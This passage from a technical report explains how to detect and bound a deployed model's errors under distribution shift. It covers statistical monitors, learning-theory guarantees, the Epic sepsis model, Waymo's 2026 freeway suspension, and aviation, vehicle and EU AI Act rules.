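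In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) estimate a deployed model's error rate from a few inputs with true labels and many without. They label all the inputs with a second model and use the true labels to correct its bias. Suppose the deployed model disagrees with the second model's labels on 6% of the unlabelled inputs. On the inputs with true labels, it disagrees with the second model's labels on 7% but is wrong on 10%. The corrected estimate is 6% + (10% − 7%) = 9%.

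In one experiment, a stream of photographs became gradually noisier, and one true label was available for every 15 unlabelled inputs. The average error since the start passed the permitted limit at step 600. A monitor that used both the labels and the unlabelled inputs raised an alarm at about step 760, and one that used only the labels at about step 800. A monitor without labels never raised an alarm. In a test on a language model that answered questions, the error passed the limit at step 280, and the first two monitors raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530 respectively. The unlabelled inputs therefore helped only modestly, and the permitted chance of a false alarm was high, at 25%.

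Part of the delay comes from monitoring the average error since deployment. Suppose a model has an error rate of 5% for 1,000 steps and 15% after that, and the limit is 10%. The average doesn't pass the limit for another 1,000 steps. An operator who wants to react faster has to monitor the average over a recent period instead.

### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

A concept shift changes the right answers, sometimes without changing the unlabelled data. If the landing pad's operator starts counting somebody in a parked buggy as a person on the pad, the pictures, the model's outputs and the disagreement between models trained on the old labels all stay the same. No test on unlabelled pictures can detect this change, however many pictures it uses.

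Prinster and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. If a new strain of bacteria made children much sicker, the mix of patients' ages might not change, and only their diagnoses would show that the model had become wrong.

A model's accuracy in use can be far from its reported accuracy, as happened with a sepsis model sold to hospitals by Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital records software. The model repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for telling patients who develop sepsis from those who don't.

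In a study published in 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospitals, and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis, and 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Ginsberg and colleagues cite the model as an example of harm from a mismatch between training and use.

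Part of the problem was probably that Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing records, which reflect when doctors treated it, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. A hospital that cares about the clinical condition therefore needs different predictions for the same patients. The patients and hospital routines also differed, and the published figures don't show how much each difference contributed.

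Without diagnoses, a hospital could have seen that the model flagged 18% of stays, but not that most of the flags were wrong. Changes in unlabelled outputs can still be a useful warning. At 24 American hospitals, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% when the COVID-19 pandemic began. Tracking the alert rate would have revealed the rise within a day or two, but not whether the additional alerts were right.

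Checking the diagnoses from 700 stays at Michigan, about 49 of which would have involved sepsis, would have been enough to reveal the low accuracy. With a true AUC of 0.63, the 95% interval from that sample would be roughly 0.54 to 0.72, entirely below the lowest figure Epic reported.

Lyons and colleagues (2023) later found that the model's accuracy varied considerably among nine hospitals in one network, so a check at one hospital doesn't establish its accuracy at another. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), again at Michigan, showed that the result also depends on which scores the tester counts. The AUC was 0.87 when they used scores from the whole stay, but 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. With only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, it was close to 0.5, no better than guessing. The model had apparently picked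 up signs that the doctors already suspected sepsis. Even with labels, a tester would miss this without leaving out the scores that come too late to help.

Epic released a revised version in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data. Retraining changes the reference data for every test in this table, so a hospital has to collect the reference data again afterward.

| Assumption | Suitable test | Data needed | How the test can fail |
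|---|---|---|---|
| A value stays within a range | Compare every reading with the limits | Readings from a working instrument | A wrong unit can produce a value inside the range |
| A condition has a stated frequency | Binomial test, or a running bet | A record of the condition, such as 480 independent pictures to tell 8% from 5% | Related inputs or uncorrected repeated looks cause false alarms |
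| One quantity keeps its distribution | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | A reference batch and a new batch | It misses changes in how quantities are related |
| Images or text resemble the reference data | MMD or a domain classifier | Two unlabelled batches, often of several hundred inputs or more | It reacts to harmless shifts and misses small ones |
| The model's answers keep their usual mixture | Comparison of the model's outputs | Outputs only | It misses shifts that leave the outputs unchanged |
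| The training data still settle the answers | Detectron or D3M | Unlabelled inputs, and for Detectron the training data | It misses a change in the right answers |
| Accuracy has not fallen by more than a margin | Suitability Filter | Unlabelled inputs, labelled old data and ideally a few new labels | Confident errors make the estimate too high |
| The same input still has the same right answer | WATCH, or direct tracking of errors | Right answers from use | Labels may arrive late or follow the wrong definition |

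## What can be proved when a shift test passes

When a shift test raises no alarm, the operator still doesn't know how many of the model's answers are wrong. For some simple kinds of model, however, one can prove that a model that passes a test on unlabelled inputs makes no more than a certain number of errors.

Suppose each input is one number between 0 and 1, and the right answer is "yes" above some unknown threshold and "no" below it. In the training data, the highest "no" is at 0.42 and the lowest "yes" is at 0.45, so the threshold lies in the gap between them. The developer picks 0.435. Every threshold that fits the training data gives the same answers outside the gap, so the classifier must be correct on those inputs. If 3 of 1,000 new inputs fall in the gap, at most 3 answers are wrong, an error rate of at most 0.3% on that batch. For later inputs from the same source, the limit is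 about 0.8% at 95% confidence, because the share that falls in the gap varies by chance from batch to batch.

A two-sample test can detect a harmless shift and miss a harmful one. Suppose the training inputs were spread evenly and the new ones all lie between 0.8 and 0.9. Any two-sample test would detect this shift, but the classifier gets every input right. Suppose instead that one new input in ten moves to 0.43 and the rest stay evenly spread. The largest difference between the two cumulative distributions is then about 6 percentage points. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on two batches of 1,000 could easily miss that difference, even though more than 10% of the classifier's answers could be wrong.

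### Soundness and completeness

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, turned this idea into a general framework, first released in 2023. An algorithm receives labelled inputs from a training distribution *D* and unlabelled inputs from a new distribution *D*′. It either rejects the new data or accepts and outputs a classifier *h*. In the simplest version, one unknown rule *f* from a known class, such as all thresholds, gives the right answers on both distributions. The algorithm must have two properties, for a permitted error ε and a permitted chance of failure δ:

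- **Soundness**: with probability at least 1 − δ, if the algorithm accepts, then *h*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*) for at most a share ε of inputs from *D*′.
- **Completeness**: if *D*′ = *D*, the algorithm accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Soundness has to hold for every possible *D*′. An algorithm that always rejects is sound, so the definition needs completeness to rule it out.

Completeness increases the number of training labels needed. If inputs are evenly spread, about 3% of unshifted data would fall in the gap from 0.42 to 0.45, so a test that allows at most 1% there would usually reject such data. To avoid this, the developer needs a narrower gap, which takes more labels. With *n* labelled inputs the gap averages about 2/*n*, so 1,000 labels would reduce it to about 0.2%.

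When δ is 5%, soundness means that a harmful batch has at most a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't guarantee that 95% of accepted batches are fine. Suppose 90 of 100 batches are harmful and the other ten are unshifted. On average, up to 4.5 harmful batches and at least 9.5 unshifted ones would pass, so nearly a third of the accepted batches could be harmful.

### What λ measures

Real labels rarely follow a simple rule exactly. The general version therefore allows any labels on either distribution and measures how well a single rule could fit both:

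λ = min<sub>*f*</sub> [err<sub>train</sub>(*f*) + err<sub>new</sub>(*f*)],

where the minimum runs over all rules in the class. If the best compromise is a threshold that is wrong on 2% of the training inputs and 3% of the new ones, λ is 5%. If the true threshold moves from 0.43 to 0.63 and the inputs stay evenly spread, λ is 20%, because any threshold in between loses on one distribution what it gains on the other.

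The guarantee on *h* now depends on λ. In the original paper, it was a constant times λ, plus ε. For the most general method the constant was 32, so the guarantee is vacuous once λ exceeds about 3%.

### From a gap to a region of disagreement

A *halfspace* extends a threshold to inputs with several measurements. It multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the sum exceeds a limit. With two measurements, its boundary is a straight line.

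Suppose the line passes through the origin and the training data fix its direction to within 1° either way. The possible lines sweep out two wedges that together cover 4° of the circle. These wedges are the *disagreement region*, where rules that fit the training data give different answers. If the inputs are spread equally in all directions, 1.1% of them fall in this region. As with the gap, the tester counts how many new inputs fall there.

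The region has to be small on the training distribution, or the test would reject unshifted data. If the learned rule is within ε′ of the true one, the region contains a fraction ε′θ of the training distribution, where θ is the *disagreement coefficient*. Klivans and colleagues require ε′θ ≤ ε/2, where ε is the error to be certified. For threshold rules, θ is 2, so certifying an error of 1% requires learning the rule to within 0.25%.

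The method fails when the boundary can be far from the origin. Suppose each input consists of 100 measurements that each follow a standard normal distribution, and the boundary is 10 standard deviations from the origin. Almost every training input gets the same label, so the boundary's direction can't be inferred from the data. Any input at least 10 units from the origin could be on the far side of the boundary, and nearly half of ordinary inputs are that far away.

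Here the tester can use *moments*, which are averages of products of measurements, such as the average of *x*<sub>1</sub>²*x*<sub>2</sub>. For normally distributed inputs, the fourth power of the distance from the origin along any one direction averages 3. If the new data have the same moments up to the fourth, at most 3/10⁴ = 0.03% of them can be more than 10 units out in any given direction. A model that always gives the common label is then almost always right, whichever way the boundary faces. The check is laborious because 100 measurements have about 4.6 million such moments.

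### Why matching moments can be enough

Moment matching also works for other rules that simple polynomials can bracket. Suppose one polynomial is never below the rule's output, another is never above it, and the average squared gap between them is small on the training distribution. These bounds hold at every input, so they also hold on the new data. The squared gap is itself a polynomial, so its average is a weighted sum of moments. If the moments match, this average is also small on the new data, and a polynomial fitted to the training labels will still be close to the rule there.

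These are some of the main results in the original paper, for *d* measurements:

| Class of rules | Training inputs | Running time | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Single-peaked (isotropic log-concave), such as normal | Polynomial in *d* and 1/ε | O(λ) + ε |
| All halfspaces, with noise-free labels | Standard normal | *d*<sup>O(log 1/ε)</sup> | ε |
| All halfspaces | Standard normal, or random ±1 values | *d*<sup>Õ(1/ε²)</sup> | 32λ + ε |
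| Decision trees with *s* nodes | Random ±1 values | *d*<sup>O(log(*s*/ε))</sup> | 32λ + ε |

O omits constant factors, and Õ omits logarithmic factors as well. Without these factors, an ε of 10% would give a running time of about *d*<sup>2.3</sup> in the second row and *d*<sup>100</sup> in the third, so allowing for noisy labels makes the algorithm much slower.

Some classes of rules require too many inputs for this to be practical. One example is *monotone* rules, which never change from "yes" to "no" when a measurement goes up. Klivans and colleagues proved that any such algorithm for these rules needs at least 2<sup>0.04*d*</sup> training or new inputs when the number of measurements, *d*, is large. For 1,000 measurements, that is about a trillion inputs.

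In *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) studied rules that require several halfspace conditions to hold at once. They assumed that each label applies to at least a fraction ε of the training inputs, which a developer can check by counting labels. For a single halfspace, they proved that no polynomial-time method based on statistical averages can do without this assumption.

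### Testing for one classifier

Moment matching does not depend on which classifier the operator wants to use. An older measure, the *discrepancy distance*, has a similar fault. It is the largest change, from the training inputs to the new ones, in how often any two classifiers in the class disagree. When the new inputs all lie between 0.8 and 0.9, classifiers with thresholds at 0.8 and 0.9 disagree on all of them but on only 10% of the training inputs. The discrepancy distance is therefore at least 90 percentage points, even though the classifier with its threshold at 0.435 makes no errors.

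In *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024) fix the classifier *h* and compare it only with rules in a chosen neighbourhood. In the example, the resulting *localized discrepancy* is zero or less if the neighbourhood is the thresholds from 0.42 to 0.45. A smaller neighbourhood makes testing easier, but training must then guarantee that the true rule lies inside it.

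For rules that polynomials can bracket, the neighbourhood can be the whole class. The tester compares averages of *h*(*x*) times each product of measurements, known as Chow parameters, as well as the moments themselves. If they match, *h* disagrees with any rule in the class at most ε more often on the new data than on the training data. Let *f*\* be the rule that attains λ. Then

err<sub>new</sub>(*h*) ≤ P<sub>new</sub>[*h* ≠ *f*\*] + err<sub>new</sub>(*f*\*)
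≤ P<sub>train</sub>[*h* ≠ *f*\*] + ε + err<sub>new</sub>(*f*\*)
≤ err<sub>train</sub>(*h*) + λ + ε.

The second step uses the test, and the others use only the fact that if *h* is wrong, either *f*\* is wrong too or the two disagree. The limit no longer has the old factor of 32, and it is 8% when the training error is 2%, λ is 5% and ε is 1%.

The same paper treats testing as a separate step from training. For combinations of halfspaces with noise-free labels, training can take exponential time in the number of halfspaces, but the test takes only polynomial time. The test checks how many new inputs lie close to the classifier's boundary or far from the origin. An operator with a modest computer could therefore test a classifier that somebody else trained using far more computation. The test also accepts many distributions that look quite different from the training data, including some with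 several peaks.

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes another term. Without any shift, λ is twice the lowest possible training error, so the guarantee above allows three times that error, while ordinary learning theory allows it only once. Stavropoulos proposes training *h* so that every rule in the class disagrees with *h* on the new inputs at a rate of at most that rule's training error plus ε. Applied to *f*\*, this gives err<sub>new</sub>(*h*) ≤ λ + ε, or 6% instead of 8% in the example. The paper also proves that, for halfspaces and normally distributed training inputs, methods based on statistical averages need time of at least *d*<sup>Ω(1/ε)</sup>, so halving ε roughly squares the minimum time.

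### Why the first tests rejected harmless shifts

Completeness only guarantees that a test will accept when the two distributions are identical, and the first tests could reject after almost any difference between them. Suppose 9,999 of 10,000 new inputs follow the standard normal distribution and one has a measurement of 20. That input adds 20⁴/10,000 = 16 to an average fourth power that should be 3. A moment test would reject the batch, even though that input can cause at most one error in 10,000 predictions.

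*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) changed the definition to require a *tolerant* tester, which must accept whenever the total variation distance between *D* and *D*′ is at most θ (a tolerance here, unrelated to the disagreement coefficient). This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. The error guarantee becomes O(λ) + 2θ + ε, so a tolerance of 1% adds 2 percentage points to the error bound.

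Their method checks only that the average square of each polynomial is not too much larger on the new data than on the training data. When a polynomial fails, the program removes the inputs on which its square is largest, choosing the cut-off so that the removed region holds a far larger share of the new data than of the training data. It then looks for another polynomial that fails. In the example, it would remove the input at 20. A tester built this way accepts if it removes few inputs, and it counts those inputs as possible errors. The tolerant tester also accepts, with high probability, if no kind of input is more than twice as frequent as it was in training, which permits quite large shifts.

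The removal step also gives a classifier that declines individual inputs instead of a whole batch. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, made this much faster for several classes by choosing what to remove with Chow parameters. Their guarantee shows what it costs to decline rarely. If η is the share of training-like inputs that the classifier may decline, the error on accepted new inputs is at most

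λ<sub>new</sub> + (λ<sub>train</sub> + opt)/η + ε,

where λ<sub>new</sub> and λ<sub>train</sub> are the two parts of λ and opt is the lowest training error in the class. If λ<sub>train</sub> and opt are both 0.2%, the middle term is 4% when the classifier may decline one input in ten, and 20% when it may decline only one in fifty.

### Assumptions that the tests leave unchecked

All these proofs depend on the class of rules. Suppose the right answer is "yes" only between 0.43 and 0.8, and all the training inputs were below 0.7. A threshold classifier can fit the training data perfectly but wrongly answer "yes" for every input above 0.8. Even if half the new inputs are above 0.8, the gap test can still give an error bound of 0.3%.

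The proofs also need training inputs of a known shape, such as a normal distribution, which camera pictures and hospital records don't have. Developers can test some such assumptions on their own data, but they can't simply drop them. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) showed in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, without any assumption about the training distribution, rejecting whole batches is computationally as hard as declining individual inputs, which researchers already believed to be intractable even for halfspaces. They also showed that an efficient algorithm exists for halfspaces with any training distribution if the developer can ask for the labels of chosen inputs before the new data arrive. A developer with a good simulator might be able to do that.

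No test on unlabelled data can check the remaining assumption, that λ is small. Klivans and colleagues prove this by comparing two cases with identical inputs. The new labels follow the same rule as the training labels in the first case and are all reversed in the second. The algorithm receives the same data in both cases, so it must behave the same way. In the first case, completeness means that it accepts, and soundness means that its classifier is nearly always right. It therefore also accepts in the second case, where the same classifier is nearly always wrong. The guarantee still holds, because λ is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, but the operator can't tell which case applies.

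A complete reversal is contrived, as they say, but the argument also holds for a much smaller change. When the threshold moves from 0.43 to 0.63 and the inputs don't change, the classifier's error rises to about 20% and every test in this section still passes. Practical monitors also fail to detect this concept shift.

A tester can avoid the problem by labelling inputs from the new source. If the tester labels 299 randomly drawn inputs and finds no errors, the earlier rule for tests without a failure puts the error rate on that source below 1% at 95% confidence. This bound does not depend on a class of rules, a normal distribution or λ. The unlabelled tests need more assumptions, so they are worth using only where labels are too slow or too expensive to collect for each new source.

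### The distance to deep networks

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks. For networks with one hidden layer and a smooth S-shaped response, the running time is polynomial if the training inputs are bounded and satisfy a further technical condition. For deeper networks with more general responses, the time is exponential, and each extra layer doubles the exponent in the bound. The proof also needs a limit on the size of the new labels, which again unlabelled data can't confirm.

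The algorithm fits a polynomial that performs comparably to the best network in the class, instead of training a network in the usual way, so the guarantee doesn't cover a network that somebody has already trained. The Chow test can be applied to any classifier, including a deep network, but it requires too many averages to be practical. For example, a colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values and about 3.7 trillion moments up to the fourth order.

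Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, give a more practical method. They train a critic, a linear model on the deployed network's own features, to agree with the network on old data and disagree with it on new data, much as Detectron does. The limit on the network's new error is its old error, plus the rise in the critic's disagreement from old data to new, plus an allowance for sampling. Suppose the network is wrong on 5% of old inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of old inputs and 20% of new ones. With 10,000 inputs in each batch and 95% confidence, the limit is 5 + 18 + 2.7, or about 26%.

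The limit held in nearly all of Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments on image benchmarks, where other methods often overestimate accuracy. It assumes that the true labels don't raise the disagreement more than the critic does. They point out that this assumption is equivalent to the limit itself, apart from the sampling allowance. The support for it is therefore experimental, and it could fail on a new kind of shift.

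A badly trained critic makes the limit too low, which is dangerous because the model's true error may exceed it. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* proves that the training objectives in earlier work, including Rosenfeld and Garg's, can miss the greatest possible disagreement even with unlimited data. Training with the paper's corrected objective produced a larger disagreement in almost 80% of the scenarios tested, so many of the earlier limits were lower than they should have been.

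## Acting on the results and meeting regulators' demands

Suppose tests show that the landing-pad detector misses 40% of people at dusk, just outside its declared domain. The operator can narrow the declared domain, add a monitor and a fallback, retrain the model and widen the domain, or accept the risk and record the reasons. The operator can also combine these responses, and each needs different evidence.

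### Narrowing the domain

The declaration already excludes dusk, but an aircraft can start a landing inside the domain and finish it outside. Suppose the declared minimum is 1,000 lux, the detector starts to fail below 950, the light halves every five minutes and a landing takes three minutes. An aircraft that starts its landing at 1,000 lux touches down at 660. It has to start at 1,440 lux or more to finish above 950, so the operator should raise the minimum for starting a landing to at least 1,440.

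The operator then needs evidence that the model meets its requirement throughout the smaller domain, and that the system can recognise the new boundary and respond safely on reaching it. The smaller domain needs fresh tests, because the tests used to choose the boundary are poor evidence that the model meets its requirement. Suppose a tester runs 100 tests in each of ten bands of light, and the true failure rate is 5% in every band. By chance, the worst band will typically have eight or nine failures. If the operator excludes that band, the measured failure rate in the others falls to about 4.6%, although the model is no better there than before.

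### Waymo's freeway rides

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, began offering freeway rides in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, as saying that on freeways "the edge cases are different". One of Waymo's engineering directors added that collisions at freeway speeds are more severe.

Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes the operating domain that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had approved. It includes freeways and all other roads open to ride-hailing, all speed limits, all hours, and all weather except widespread snow or ice on the road. Outside these conditions, the car is "designed to be capable of achieving a minimal risk condition", meaning a safe state such as being stopped.

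In April and May 2026, Waymo cars drove into closed work zones on freeways. The company paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. Its recall report described more than a dozen such entries, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Freeway driving resumed in July, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports.

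On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. On 11 November, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes a DMV spokesperson who called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering active construction zones.

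Waymo said the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in all its markets, telling Engadget that it was doing so "to evaluate our performance". It continued rides on city streets and freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel.

Waymo's statement omits important conditions, such as road works and police traffic breaks, so it's unclear whether a closed lane was inside the declared domain. If it was, the cars failed at a task that the DMV had approved them for, and if it wasn't, they failed to reach a safe state.

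Adding the condition "no active construction closures" would have kept most freeway rides running, but a car can follow it only if it recognises a closure, and the cars had just failed to do so. Excluding all freeways stops far more rides, but a car can tell from its map and position whether it is on one.

The car could also receive closures as data. Sierra Daily News reports that California's updated rules let local emergency officials declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave and stay out of. The same approach would work for road works if somebody reported every closure promptly and accurately.

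City streets have road works too, and the published statements don't give the rate at which Waymo's cars enter closures there. One argument for treating faster roads differently is that crashes there can be more severe, since a car at 65 miles per hour has nearly seven times the kinetic energy of the same car at 25. Waymo reports an 82% reduction in injury crashes, but that figure is an average over all its driving, so it can't show how often a car that meets a closed lane drives into it.

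Before the DMV lifts the restriction, it wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV noted that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for the May incidents. Published accounts don't specify how many tests would be enough. By the earlier rule for tests without a failure, 299 independent encounters with closures and no entries would support an entry rate below 1%. If the fleet met 1,000 closures a week, that rate would still allow up to ten entries a week, so the DMV might reasonably ask for many more test encounters.

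### Adding a monitor and a fallback

A monitor lets the operator keep the domain as it is and act only when conditions turn bad. The operator needs measurements of how often the monitor detects the bad condition, how often it raises a false alarm, how long the fallback takes, and how often it succeeds. These measurements should come from runs of the whole system. The drone monitor at Cochstedt would not yet meet this standard, because its flights didn't test the fallback.

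Suppose 1% of landings with a person on the pad take place at dusk, and the detector misses 40% of those people. Without a monitor, it misses 40 people at dusk in every 10,000 landings with a person on the pad. If the monitor recognises dusk 90% of the time and the fallback then works 95% of the time, 14.5% of those misses remain, or about six in 10,000 landings.

That calculation assumes the monitor is just as likely to react when the detector misses somebody as when it doesn't. Both use the same camera, so a dirty lens could make both fail at once. If the monitor reacts to only half of the detector's misses, 21 remain instead of six. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling evidence without considering such common causes of failure. The tester should therefore measure the monitor's detection rate separately on the inputs the detector gets wrong.

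### Retraining and widening the domain

Retraining is attractive because it removes the failure instead of avoiding it, but once the test pictures that revealed the failure are used for training, they can no longer reliably show whether it is fixed. Suppose the detector missed 40 of 100 people in the dusk pictures, and the developers add those pictures to the training data. The retrained detector might miss only two of the same 100 people but 15 of 100 in new dusk pictures. It does better on the old pictures mostly because it has memorized them.

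Test pictures kept out of training can still give an inflated score if the developers use them to choose between models. Suppose they train 20 versions that each find 85% of people at dusk, and luck affects each version's score independently. On 100 pictures, the best version will typically score about 91%. Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper* on machine learning, published in 2024, warns that going back to correct the data or the training settings may invalidate the test set, in which case the developer needs a new, independent one.

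Once the model has been trained on dusk pictures, new dusk pictures can show whether it works at dusk, but not how it performs in unfamiliar light. Testing that requires pictures from outside the expanded training distribution, such as ones taken at night or in smoke. The robot model trained on new camera viewpoints showed the same limit when its starting pose changed.

The developers also have to repeat the old tests, because retraining can make the model worse where it used to work. Suppose the miss rate falls from 40% to 15% at dusk but rises from 13% to 14% in daylight. If only 1% of landings take place at dusk, the overall miss rate rises from 13.3% to 14.0%.

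Under EASA's paper, even a modest extension of the operating domain requires substantial work. A developer who wants to use a function approved for one airport at another is expected to review the domain's boundaries, obtain new data for the changed conditions, and repeat the tests of performance, stability and robustness.

### Accepting the risk with reasons

Some conditions are too rare or too harmless to justify corrective action. For these conditions, the record should state how often the condition occurs, how often the model fails in it, how serious a failure would be, who accepted the risk, and what would lead to the decision being reviewed.

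"We have never seen it" is a weak reason without the number of landings observed. If smoke drifted over the pad in none of 300 landings, it could still occur in almost 1% of landings. If there was none in 3,000 independent landings, that upper limit falls to about 1 in 1,000. If the detector fails half the time in smoke, the upper limit on failures due to smoke is then about one in 2,000 landings. Whether that is acceptable depends on what else protects the person on the pad.

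*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) recommends that a developer state the remaining risk and set a rule in advance for when a significant change requires a new evaluation. For example, the operator could reopen the decision if the smoke appears in at least three of the next 500 landings. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, that would happen only about 1.4% of the time.

### What the rules require

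The rules for a learned model depend on how and where it is used. In aviation, EASA publishes guidance, and EUROCAE and SAE International are drafting a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983. ISO 21448 and UL 4600 are standards for automated vehicles. Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets legal requirements for systems the Act classifies as high-risk.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Tests outside the declared domain |
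|---|---|---|
| EASA's *Concept Paper*, Issue 02 | Guidance, not binding | Recommended, in the form of out-of-distribution tests |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Not mentioned in the 2025 public outline |
| ISO 21448 | Published | Not required in general, but foreseeable misuse can make them necessary |
| UL 4600 | Published | Evidence required on leaving the domain, but no particular test |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | In force, but not yet applicable | Not mentioned |

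#### EASA's guidance

EASA's paper sets objectives and suggests ways to meet them. Under objective DA-03, the developer defines the parameters of the declared domain, with their ranges and the relations between them. EASA also tells developers to pay attention to edge cases, corner cases, outliers, inliers and novelties, the same categories that Kaakai and colleagues define.

DM-08, one of two objectives that concern coverage, requires the developer to reassess the declared domain and check that the test data cover all of it. Cell counts, as used for VerticalCAS, are one way to check this. The data must be both complete and representative. These requirements can conflict, so a developer may need two test sets.

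LM-16 requires performance tests to cover "all pairs" of domain parameters, which appears to mean pairwise testing. It also requires tests of stability, or resistance to small disturbances such as sensor noise. These have to cover the whole domain, which can take thousands of times as many tests.

Objective LM-13 is the closest to testing outside the assumptions. It requires the developer to verify that the trained model is robust in adverse conditions. The suggested tests include edge and corner cases inside the domain, out-of-distribution cases, and cases designed to mislead the model. IMP-10 requires the same verification for the version of the model that runs on the aircraft's hardware, again with out-of-distribution cases.

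Because out-of-distribution inputs can lie inside the declared domain, a developer could follow this advice without testing beyond the declared limits. But the paper allows artificial test data from "beyond flight envelope" where real data are unavailable, which suggests that EASA expects some tests there.

EASA is still revising the guidance. Comments on its proposed Issue 03 (2026), which adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation, closed on 12 August. In a September 2026 paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA suggests asking applicants whether their evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". That wording is broader than LM-13's, and a reviewer can use it now.

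#### The draft aviation standard

The ED-324/ARP6983 standard is behind schedule. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to American regulators, gave a publication target of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. EUROCAE's page for *WG-114*, the working group developing the standard, now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Guidance on applying it should follow by mid-2027.

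The first issue of the standard will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Aviation grades components from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety, and the draft excludes A and B. The landing-pad detector might therefore fall outside the standard unless other safeguards lowered its grade.

The 2025 outline describes the development process and its objectives, but doesn't mention tests outside the declared domain. The final text may cover them. Fateh Kaakai, who helped define the categories of outlier and novelty, co-chairs the working group.

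#### Standards for automated vehicles

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, for example when a camera works as designed but low sun hides a pedestrian. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer analyses what could trigger a hazard, tests the known hazardous scenarios, and searches for unknown ones, for instance by driving many miles on real roads or running random simulations. The developer aims to reduce both the known and unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable. PRISSMA, a French project on testing automated vehicles, takes some of the factors in its test scenarios from this kind of analysis.

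Unknown hazardous scenarios often lie inside the declared domain because the declaration omits the parameter that makes them dangerous, so much of the search takes place there. ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which can include a driver switching on a motorway system in a town. Testers have to go outside the declared domain to examine that case.

A developer can't show by searching that no unknown hazards remain, but can estimate how quickly new ones are still appearing. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard method, puts the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind at roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. Suppose 10,000 hours of driving reveal 12 kinds of hazard that each occurred in only one hour. The chance of meeting a new kind in the next hour is then about 12 in 10,000, or 1 in 830. The estimate holds only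 while the roads and traffic stay the same.

UL 4600 instead requires a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The argument must cover how the vehicle detects that it is leaving its declared domain and how it responds. The standard doesn't prescribe a road test or pass mark, so the developer has to justify the chosen tests to an independent assessor. It also requires measurements in service that can show that a claim in the argument has become false. For example, a single recorded entry into a closed work zone would disprove the claim that the cars stay out of such zones.

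#### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and backup plans are one permitted way to achieve this. The article does not mention a declared domain or tests outside one.

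Articles 9 and 13 come closer to requiring tests outside the declared operating assumptions. Article 9 requires developers to consider foreseeable misuse and to test against measures and thresholds defined beforehand. Article 13 requires the instructions to state known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy. A developer who has never tested the model in fog, for example, would find it hard to state honestly whether fog affects its accuracy.

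These requirements don't apply yet because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, credit and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices and lifts. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so retraining an older system could bring it under the Act if the model changes significantly.

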